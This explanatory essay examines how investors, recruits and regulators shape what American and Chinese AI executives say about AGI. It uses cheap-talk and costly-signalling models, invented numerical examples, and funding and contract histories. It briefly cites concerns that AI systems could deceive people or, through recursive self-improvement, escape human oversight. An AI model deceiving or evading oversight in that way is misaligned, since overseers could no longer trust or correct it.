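# How investors, recruits and regulators shape what American and Chinese AI executives say about AGI

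## What AI executives say about AGI and who is listening

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Several of the largest AI developers in the United States and China name AGI as their goal. Their leaders discuss it with investors, researchers they want to hire, and officials who can permit or forbid their work. Outsiders rely heavily on these statements because the companies know more about their unreleased systems than anyone else does, but the speakers also stand to gain or lose by what their listeners believe.

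### One word, several meanings

The term AGI is older than the AI companies that now use it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, cites a 1997 definition from a discussion of international security. It described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term in the early 2000s, belonged to a small group of researchers who wanted their field to aim at thinking machines again. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), that in the 1990s people considered anyone with that ambition a "nutcase".

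Goertzel's group expected AGI to lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), because nothing limits intelligence to the human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who say AGI now mean ASI. He thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they could attempt almost any task, even when they did it badly. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks today's models still fall short because they need so much text and computing power.

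Because the term AGI is so loose, a company can adapt its meaning to different audiences. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best-documented case. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and declares that the company's primary duty is to humanity, a message well suited to recruits and worried officials. Microsoft, OpenAI's main corporate partner from 2019, needed a more precise definition because under their agreement it would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed.

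*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces later changes to the clause's wording. In December 2024, the news site The Information described documents OpenAI had given investors, which said AGI would exist only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold makes sense as protection for investors, who could otherwise lose their rights whenever OpenAI chose to declare AGI, but it doesn't follow from the ordinary meaning of "general intelligence". In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that independent experts would check any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

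On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of this exchange and calls AGI a marketing term. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived.

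AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted one. Astra was a real advance. It scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. The contract may therefore have had no effect on the timing of the announcement. Still, the announcement would have cost more a year earlier. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?") (吴, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an extremely vague term shortly before the launch. This Chinese commentary treats such announcements as tools for moving capital and markets.

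The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous, because it can mean "general-purpose AI", a much more modest goal. When the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for its development in spring 2023, some foreign readers took this as the start of a race to human-level machines. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, staged a debate on the question in early 2025, in which the sceptic noted that a *People's Daily* article a couple of months after the meeting had explained the term by contrasting specialised AI with systems that can do many tasks.

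William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disagree. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that writers use the two terms interchangeably in thousands of Chinese AI documents, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Both observations can be true, since general usage does not settle what the Politburo meant on one occasion. The Party newspaper's explanation is more direct evidence of that meaning.

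### The companies and their leaders

The American executives who come up most often are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. OpenAI and Anthropic both grew on outside investors' money. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London, and Google bought it in 2014. Zuckerberg built Meta on Facebook. Hassabis and Zuckerberg can draw on the income of large advertising businesses, so they have had less need to persuade venture funds, but they compete for the same researchers as OpenAI and Anthropic and answer to the same governments.

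The Chinese executives are less well known abroad. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and, before it, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for DeepSeek's early work. Zhipu, which also uses the name Z.ai, began at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tang Jie is its co-founder and leading scientist, and Zhang Peng is its chief executive. Yan Junjie runs MiniMax, and Yang Zhilin runs Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Eddie Wu heads Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, which develops the Qwen models and has also invested in Zhipu and Moonshot.

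### The contrast between the two countries

Analysts tend to report that American leaders speak publicly of AGI and its dangers, while Chinese official language stresses applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), a typical example, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, in the hope of building systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Chinese developers, short of advanced chips and steered by government policy, compete on efficiency, winning users and putting AI into cars, phones and robots.

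*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the five-year plan Beijing released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, and that the goal is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes the difference between the two countries to how they interpret AI progress. He says Americans ask of every new result whether AGI is close. China's political leadership does not start from the conclusion that it is, and its main AI policy of recent years, the AI+ initiative, aims to spread the technology through industry and public services. *中美AI路径分化* ("The Chinese and American AI paths diverge"), an essay by the Chinese writer 邱 (2026), makes the same distinction, describing America as pursuing AGI and China as pursuing productivity.

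OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared a late race to AGI with no time for safety precautions, and it promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close first and start helping it. Kanchwala reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* that in December 2026 Chinese AI experts rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down work on the most advanced models. The experts wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures.

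The Chinese half of the comparison is weaker because it often sets American executives beside Chinese officials. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), whose headline continues "but U.S. companies are", compares a country with companies. Much of the difference disappears when executives are compared with executives. In ChinaTalk's collection of quotations from early 2025, Liang says "Our destination is AGI" and Yang calls AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Yan compared pursuing AGI with the Long March, the Communist army's retreat of the 1930s. Tang said that Zhipu was researching superintelligence and how to keep it under control.

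Wu came closest to making a business case. He called AGI Alibaba's "ultimate goal" and defined it as AI that can do more than 80% of what humans can. He reasoned that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's GDP, an argument that would be familiar to American venture capitalists.

Not everyone in Chinese AI talks this way. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, said the best models were far from AGI and nobody knew how to get there. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* warns that founders' statements often express personal views rather than company policy, since many Chinese firms have no shared definition of AGI even internally. Chinese and American researchers may also have different kinds of AGI in mind. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to need experience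 of the physical world, for instance through robots, while Silicon Valley expects software to improve itself very fast.

That last difference was narrowing by late 2026. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang now calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and says it creates new risks for human oversight. Recursive self-improvement means AI that improves the process by which people develop AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe, but admitted that he is an outlier.

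jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, suggests a finer distinction, which he offers only as an impression: Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That would help to explain why they sound calmer about the risks. He also records that *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned in November 2026 that AI could come to threaten human survival. Two months earlier VandeHei had written that China does not get worked up about humanity-ending AI. Descriptions of what China thinks about AGI go out of date quickly.

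American and Chinese executives differ partly in where they speak and to whom. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek is the clearest example. He keeps out of public view, and only a couple of photographs of him circulate online. But according to a leaked transcript described in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026), he set out his plans to potential investors in a closed meeting of nearly four hours in May 2026. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

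### Money, talent and permission

Investors decide how much computing power a company can buy. When OpenAI took Microsoft's investment in 2019, it said its work needed a lot of capital for computation. By early 2025, according to ChinaTalk, Microsoft had invested about $14 billion in OpenAI, and Alibaba had invested $1 billion in Moonshot. Investors do not all want to hear the same thing. They include venture funds, cloud companies that want a customer as well as a stake, state-owned funds from the Gulf monarchies, funds and companies owned by China's central or local governments, and people who buy shares on a stock exchange.

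Only a few researchers can improve a leading model. Most of them could work elsewhere, and those who leave take their knowledge with them. They also move between countries. 邱 reports that in 2024 about 38% of the world's top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degrees in China, while about 59% worked for American institutions. Pay only partly determines where researchers work, and one with several offers may also consider what a laboratory is trying to build and how carefully.

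Regulators, including legislators and other officials, control permission to operate, and the two countries differ sharply in how they grant it. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie in March 2023, then waited months for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to finish its rules and license a public release. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review of new models before release was still voluntary when Astra came out and did not amount to official clearance. A Chinese company therefore needs its regulator's approval before it can launch, while an American company is more often trying to influence rules that do not exist yet.

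### Two claims about motive

With so much at stake, listeners suspect AI executives of saying what serves their own interests. In an interview reproduced by Geopolitechs, Zhu Song-Chun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, said that most people at companies who talk about AGI are entrepreneurs using the term to raise money and attract attention. Zhu has his own stake in the term, since he presents his institute's virtual child, Tong Tong, as the first AGI agent. But the suspicion is widespread, and it takes a more specific form in both the United States and China.

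The claim about the United States is that AI companies and their leaders publicly warn that their technology could cause catastrophe, including human extinction, partly to raise money or obtain favourable regulation. The claim about China is that executives say little in public about AGI, its dangers or its arrival, and talk about applications instead, and that this reflects the preferences of state investors.

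## How an audience changes a message, and how to tell strategy from belief

Both claims assume that what an executive says about AGI depends on who can reward it. Since the 1970s, economists have studied a general form of this problem, in which one person knows something, another must act on it, and their interests don't fully align. Their models show when a listener has reason to trust a speaker who would lie if it helped them, and why the same speaker can be credible to one audience and not to another, though they can't show what any executive believes.

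### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, no one can check it, and it binds no one. Much of what executives say about AGI in interviews fits that description. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why listeners can sometimes learn from such messages. In its example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with one demanding job and one undemanding job doesn't. If Sally would be bored in the undemanding job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding one with low ability, she can tell the truth and the employer can believe her, because a bad match would hurt her too. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim.

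Most real cases fall between these extremes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker who wants to exaggerate, but only up to a point. They found that listeners can believe such a speaker about roughly where the truth lies, but not exactly where. The speaker can convey more when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer.

In an example with invented numbers, a laboratory knows how close its system is to AGI on a scale from 0 to 1, and investors think every value equally likely. The laboratory would like them to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth, and no higher, because disappointed investors would punish it later. Investors can't trust a precise figure such as 0.42. They can trust a report that says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", which they will take to mean about 0.15 or 0.65. A laboratory at 0.25 would like investors to believe 0.35.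 Saying "above 0.3" would overshoot that by 0.30, while saying "below 0.3" would undershoot it by only 0.20, so the laboratory does better by telling the truth. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, investors could learn nothing from what it said.

A vague word can be more believable than a precise forecast, but only if listeners know what the word covers, and they usually don't know what counts as AGI.

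Farrell and Gibbons point out that listeners may ignore all cheap talk, which leaves the speaker no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people who share a language behave this way. Listeners generally start from the ordinary meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Costly signals

When a speaker's and listener's interests conflict too much for the listener to trust talk alone, the speaker can send a costly signal, which is an action that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not mean what they said. The classic example is education, which *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) analysed as a way for workers to show employers how productive they are.

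In his example, some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others 1, and the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units leaves a more productive worker with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is better than the 1 they would get without studying, but leaves a less productive worker with only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. So only the more productive workers study, and the employer can tell the two groups apart even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also separate them.

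The employer can learn from who studies because studying is harder for one group than for the other. If it were equally hard for everyone, both groups would make the same choice. So a sacrifice by an AI company is good evidence of belief only if it would have done more harm to a company that lacked the belief.

Spence modeled job seekers partly because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI executives face many of the same investors and officials year after year, and they benefit from a reputation for accuracy. They therefore have slightly more reason to be truthful than the speakers in the models.

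CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has applied the idea of costly signals to AI and sorts them by when and how the sender incurs the cost. A company can incur it at the outset, by building test facilities, or later, by submitting to continuing verification. Some costs shrink over time, such as those of investing in more interpretable models. A company can also tie its own hands with a public commitment, which costs little at first and becomes expensive only if the company breaks it. CSET warns that signals can be costly by accident, and that companies and governments may assess the costs differently.

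### Two audiences at once

AI executives usually have more than one audience. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models what changes when two audiences hear the same words. A speaker who knows which of two possible states of the world is true addresses two listeners. Each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the true state. The speaker cares about both listeners' choices.

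For simplicity, the speaker gets zero from any listener who acts on a false belief. The speaker gains v1 if the first listener correctly believes that state 1 is true, and v2 if she correctly believes that state 2 is true. The corresponding gains from the other listener are w1 and w2. A negative value means the speaker would rather deceive that listener in that state.

A private message to the first listener is credible if v1 and v2 are both at least zero. If one of them is negative, the speaker will lie in that state, so the speaker makes the same claim in both states and the listener learns nothing. The same rule applies to the second listener, using w1 and w2. In public the speaker must tell both listeners the same thing, so a public message is credible if v1 + w1 and v2 + w2 are both at least zero.

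Suppose that state 1 is "our AI will be transformative" and state 2 is "it is an ordinary product". The audiences are investors and regulators. These numbers are invented:

| True state | Value of the truth with investors | Value of the truth with regulators | Total in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Ordinary product | −4 | 5 | 1 |

The company would always tell investors in private that it has transformative AI, because admitting to an ordinary product would lower its payoff by 4. It would always tell regulators in private that it has an ordinary product, because they might restrict a transformative technology. Neither audience should believe what it hears in private. In public, the two incentives oppose each other, and the company does best to tell the truth because its total payoff from honesty across both audiences is positive whichever product it has.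 Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

That result depends on regulators punishing the same claim that investors reward. If alarming officials led to rules that hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself, both audiences might reward its executives for the same claim, and speaking in public would not keep them honest.

Now change the invented numbers:

| True state | Value of the truth with investors | Value of the truth with regulators | Total in public |
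|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Ordinary product | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Here the company wants investors to know the truth whether its AI is transformative or ordinary, so what it says in a closed investor meeting is informative. Its public statements are uninformative because it would call its product ordinary either way. If the AI were transformative, saying so publicly would lose the company more with regulators than it gained with investors. This is called subversion, because the regulators' presence prevents communication that would have worked without them. Liang Wenfeng's public silence and reported frankness with investors fit this pattern, but the pattern alone can't show that regulators were the reason.

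If the −5 were −2, the public total for transformative AI would be 1, and regulators could believe a statement made in public that they should not believe if it were made to them in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. In the two remaining cases, the speaker is credible in every setting (full communication) or in none (no communication).

A company may also prefer to stay silent even when people would believe what it said. In the first set of numbers, suppose that without more information investors would fund the company and regulators would leave it alone. If it stays silent, the company gets 3 if its AI is transformative and 5 if it is ordinary. If it makes honest public statements, it gets only 2 and 1. The paper's example is a boss with two candidates for one promotion, who keeps both of them by telling neither who will get it. Restraint about AGI can be the same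 kind of strategy, even if no investor asks for it.

People seem to respond to a second audience in roughly this way. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, had 48 Princeton students play these games for money, first with one listener and then with two. In ten comparisons between private and public versions, speakers changed their behaviour as the theory predicted every time, and listeners did so in eight. Listeners paid most attention to their own relationship with the speaker and partly overlooked the other listener, although this faded with practice. Investors who hear a warning addressed to Congress could easily make the same mistake. With one listener, speakers also told the truth more often than the theory predicts, and listeners trusted them more than they should have.

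The 1989 model allows only two states of the world, and some of its conclusions change when there are more. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three states private talk can be informative while no public talk is credible. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, allowed a continuous range of states and found that a public message conveys as much as a message to one listener whose interests lie between those of the two real listeners. They also found that a speaker can often convey the most by combining a public announcement with private details for each listener. Even an honest executive might therefore say more to investors than to the public.

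The result changes again when speakers can support their statements with evidence that listeners can verify. In *Lobbying with two audiences*, Koessler showed that mutual discipline then disappears and a new case appears, in which both audiences learn the truth if the speaker addresses them privately, but neither does if the speaker addresses them in public.

### Five tests

The most direct sign of strategy is a speaker telling different audiences different things around the same time. A gloomy speech one year and a cheerful one several years later prove little, because the speaker may have changed their mind. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records that Altman's statements about extreme risk have changed since 2015, when he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world.

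Differences of emphasis are harder to judge than contradictions. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) quotes a 2024 essay in which Amodei explained why he and Anthropic had avoided talking about AI's benefits. He wanted to "maximize leverage" by focusing on risks, and he worried that companies praising AI "can come off like propagandists". Openly choosing his subject with listeners in mind was a kind of strategy, but it doesn't imply that he disbelieved what he said.

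Executives may give every audience the same message without believing it, since one message can please several audiences at once. Fortune (2026) argues that Anthropic's warnings looked like diligence to engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors. Inconsistent messages are becoming legally riskier, at least in the United States. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that new state laws require companies to produce separate AI disclosures for regulators and consumers. If these diverge from what a company tells investors or says in its marketing, the company may be liable under the AI laws and under securities, fraud or consumer protection law.

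A second test is whether the message changes around funding rounds or bills. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that both companies strengthened their warnings in June 2026, in the same weeks that they announced preliminary filings for initial public offerings (IPOs). Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, said their talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing". But OpenAI had already been calling since 2023 for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capability.

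The timing of a warning is weak evidence of strategy when a company is nearly always raising money, or when the same technical advance prompts both the warning and the investment. Warnings that faded once a funding round closed or a bill failed would be stronger evidence, because a technical advance couldn't explain that change.

Another test of belief is whether the speaker said the same thing before having a commercial reason to say it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points to the 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he talked on a podcast about getting rival organisations to cooperate on safety. These earlier statements make it hard to argue that he invented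 his fears to sell Claude. Commercial motives could still shape how and when he expresses them now.

The fourth test is whether a message requires the speaker to sacrifice something. Under Spence's condition, the sacrifice must be greater for an insincere speaker. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a difficult case. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page account of its model Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic gave up sales, but it also got publicity for having a model too powerful to release, which an insincere company would have valued just as much.

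The long technical account is also useful evidence because outsiders can examine it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 conference paper, considers two competing laboratories that may each suspect the other of exaggerating a danger. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

Other offers commit a company to much less. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the world's leading developers pause together, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. According to The Star, most observers thought this condition nearly impossible to meet soon. Anthropic's internal guidelines, revised that February, bind it only to what it will refuse to do whatever its competitors do, and list separately what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't give up alone.

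Governments can also penalize companies for the positions they take. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a directive of June 5, 2026 required American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some experts saw this as a response to Anthropic's legal battle with the Pentagon. A company that keeps such limits and loses contracts shows that it cares about them, but this is much weaker evidence that it expects AI to threaten human survival.

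The last test is whether others with the same incentive say the same thing. If selling AI were enough to make people warn about it, most people who sell it would do so. But according to the Future of Life Institute, Zuckerberg said in 2024 that deception by AI systems was among the "longer-term theoretical risks". Alexander writes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. These comparisons are imperfect because Meta's advertising income gives Zuckerberg different needs from Altman's or Amodei's.

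The test can also be reversed by checking whether people who don't profit from the warning give it too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

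Alexander concludes that the commercial explanations are all "clearly false". His evidence is strong against the idea that companies made the danger up, but much weaker against the suspicion that executives choose when and how loudly to mention it, because knowing that academics are sincere doesn't help us judge why executives speak when they do.

### Why a sincere belief can also pay

A warning can be both sincere and profitable. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction advertises the technology's extraordinary power. Executives who believe the warning benefit from that advertising without planning to. Spence made the same point about students, who may signal to employers without thinking of it that way. Even AlgorithmWatch, in its hostile account *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*,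 considers it more likely that executives noticed the power of this framing than that they secretly agreed on a plan.

Audiences can also shape what the public hears without changing anybody's mind, by choosing who gets to lead a company. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 would-be founders believe AGI is close and dangerous. If investors back half of the believers and one in twenty of the others, they fund ten believers and four others. Believers then make up about 70% of funded founders, up from 20% of applicants, though nobody has lied or exaggerated. Recruits could have a similar effect by joining leaders whose beliefs they share.

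Investors could select for restraint in the same way. A Chinese state fund that prefers to hear about factories and hospitals can back founders who already talk about them, without having to tell anyone to keep quiet about AGI.

People also sort themselves by belief after a company has raised money. Alexander, drawing partly on reporting in *The New Yorker*, describes a long conflict at OpenAI between Amodei's safety faction and Brockman's business faction, which Brockman usually won. Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, where worry about AI appealed to customers and staff. Some people find even Anthropic too reckless. Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". The executives who remain at such companies probably think AI is dangerous enough to warn about but safe enough to build.

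This kind of selection is hard to detect from speeches, because the leaders it favours may have held their views for years and may say the same thing to everyone, in good times and bad. The evidence is in whom investors fund, whom researchers agree to work for and who leaves.

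## American venture capital, cloud partners and Gulf funds

Building leading AI models costs more than most of the companies doing it earn. By June 2026 Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), and one of its investors described "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for a single quarter of 2026 at $13.5 billion. Investors in such a company must expect it to become worth far more than its current products justify, and AGI gives them a reason to.

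### What a small chance of AGI is worth

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the world's workers earn $50 trillion a year, and that a company with AGI could do enough of their work to keep 2% of that, or $1 trillion a year, as profit. If investors value companies at ten times annual profit, this one would be worth $10 trillion once it earned that much. But if the profits are ten years away, investors who want a return of 15% a year would pay about a quarter of that today, or $2.5 trillion, for a company certain to succeed. Each percentage point of probability is therefore worth $25 billion.

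If the company also has an ordinary business worth $20 billion, a 1% chance of AGI makes it worth $45 billion. If its chief executive persuades investors that the chance is 2%, they would value it at $70 billion, although its products haven't changed. To raise $5 billion, it would have to sell about 11% of its shares at the lower valuation but only 7% at the higher one.

The story also makes the losses look worthwhile. If another $5 billion of computing raises the chance of AGI by half a percentage point, it adds $12.5 billion to the company's value, so an investor who accepts these figures should want the company to spend the money. Nobody can check whether the chance is 1% or 2%, so the executive has plenty of room to exaggerate.

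The effect fades as the ordinary business grows:

| | Young company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ordinary business | $20 billion | $900 billion |
| Total with a 1% chance of AGI | $45 billion | $925 billion |
| Total with a 2% chance of AGI | $70 billion | $950 billion |
| Gain from doubling the chance | 56% | 3% |

A single good or bad quarter of sales could move the large company's value by more than 3%.

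Other assumptions in the calculation could also prove wrong. Competition might push the price of AI labour so low that customers get most of the benefit, or a government might take a share of the profits. Money itself might matter less. In its operating agreement from the years when it capped investors' returns, OpenAI advised investors to think of an investment as something like a donation, and warned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Altman told an audience in 2019 that OpenAI did not know how it would make money, and that it planned to build a generally intelligent system and ask it how to do so.

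Anthropic made a more conventional case in a 2023 pitch deck, described by AIwire (2023) from TechCrunch's reporting. The company sought $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. It wrote that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy", which implied that AI companies could capture a large share of paid work. It also wrote that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", which implied that those few companies would capture it. The second claim now looks weak. When Anthropic filed for its share listing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put it ahead of OpenAI and xAI but described the lead as possibly fleeting and a winner-take-all market as unlikely.

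Safe Superintelligence comes closest to being valued on this chance alone. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and they promised to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Investors put in $1 billion that September, at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion more in April 2025, at $32 billion. With the invented figures above, a 1.3% chance of success would justify the $32 billion valuation.

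That doesn't prove its investors believed in superintelligence. A start-up with a famous founder and a few excellent researchers has resale value, and in 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy the company before hiring Gross away from it. The founders' promise to forgo products was a costly signal in Spence's sense, since people who only wanted a quick business would have been reluctant to make it. But it also spared the founders from having to show sales figures.

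### From AGI to revenue

The table below lists the main recent private funding rounds of OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI figures come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) and, for November 2026, Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). The Anthropic figures come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025), The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Anthropic's May 2026 announcement.

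| Date | Company | Sum | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 (reported) | OpenAI | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion |

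When OpenAI announced the $40 billion round, it said the money would help pave the way toward AGI. The lead investor was SoftBank, a Japanese technology group whose founder, Masayoshi Son, had told his shareholders the year before that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence. A year after that round, according to Converge Digest, OpenAI tied its $122 billion round to commercial growth, including more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers.

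Anthropic (2026) announced its $65 billion round without mentioning AGI, focusing on demand instead. Run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion, and the company needed computing power to serve its customers. Marc Stad of the investment firm Dragoneer came closest to the older kind of pitch when he called technical progress "breathtaking" and said the technology was still in its earliest days.

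Revenue can account for much of the rise in Anthropic's valuation. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, reports that run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, so it grew about fivefold over the next five months. The valuation grew about two and a half times between February and May. The periods don't match exactly, but investors evidently could pay the higher price without changing their views on AGI.

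They may still have had AGI in mind under another name. Their $965 billion valuation was about 20 times run-rate revenue, which only makes sense if they expected revenue to keep growing quickly. Telugu Times' *Claude AI* describes a January 2026 deck in which the investment firm Coatue forecast that Anthropic's revenue would rise from $18 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2031, and its value to $2 trillion by 2030. The 2026 forecast already looked too low by summer, since Anthropic had $4.8 billion of revenue in the first quarter and expected $10.9 billion in the second. The $200 billion forecast assumes that AI will do much more paid work, whether or not anyone calls that AGI.

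OpenAI's experience in late 2026 suggests that announcing AGI does little to attract investors once they can examine a business. Landymore, citing the *Financial Times*, writes that OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion in September, the month of Brockman's "AGI era" briefing. Demand was weak, so it lowered the target to $20 billion, and in early December it was still struggling to reach it. Investors complained about opaque finances and how fast OpenAI was using up cash. They also remembered that in September it had put its annualized revenue at $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. AI shares were falling generally, which would have hurt any company raising money, but if talk of AGI still swayed investors much, it would probably have helped OpenAI more that autumn.

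### AGI as a contract term

Unlike venture funds, Microsoft stood to lose from the arrival of AGI under its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI explained in 2019, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that selling a product was the obvious way to pay for computing but would have changed the company's focus, so it chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

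Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025). An executive who said AGI was close was therefore implying that venture investors' shares might soon be worth more and Microsoft's licence less. The $100 billion profit threshold reduced that risk for Microsoft.

Altman distanced himself from the term AGI while the two companies were renegotiating. In January 2025, shortly before raising $40 billion for research and computing, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". In August, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5, CNBC asked him whether the model brought the world closer to AGI. He replied that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people define it in different ways. At the time, he was selling a new version of ChatGPT to consumers and businesses, many of whom had hoped for more from it,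 and OpenAI was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $500 billion.

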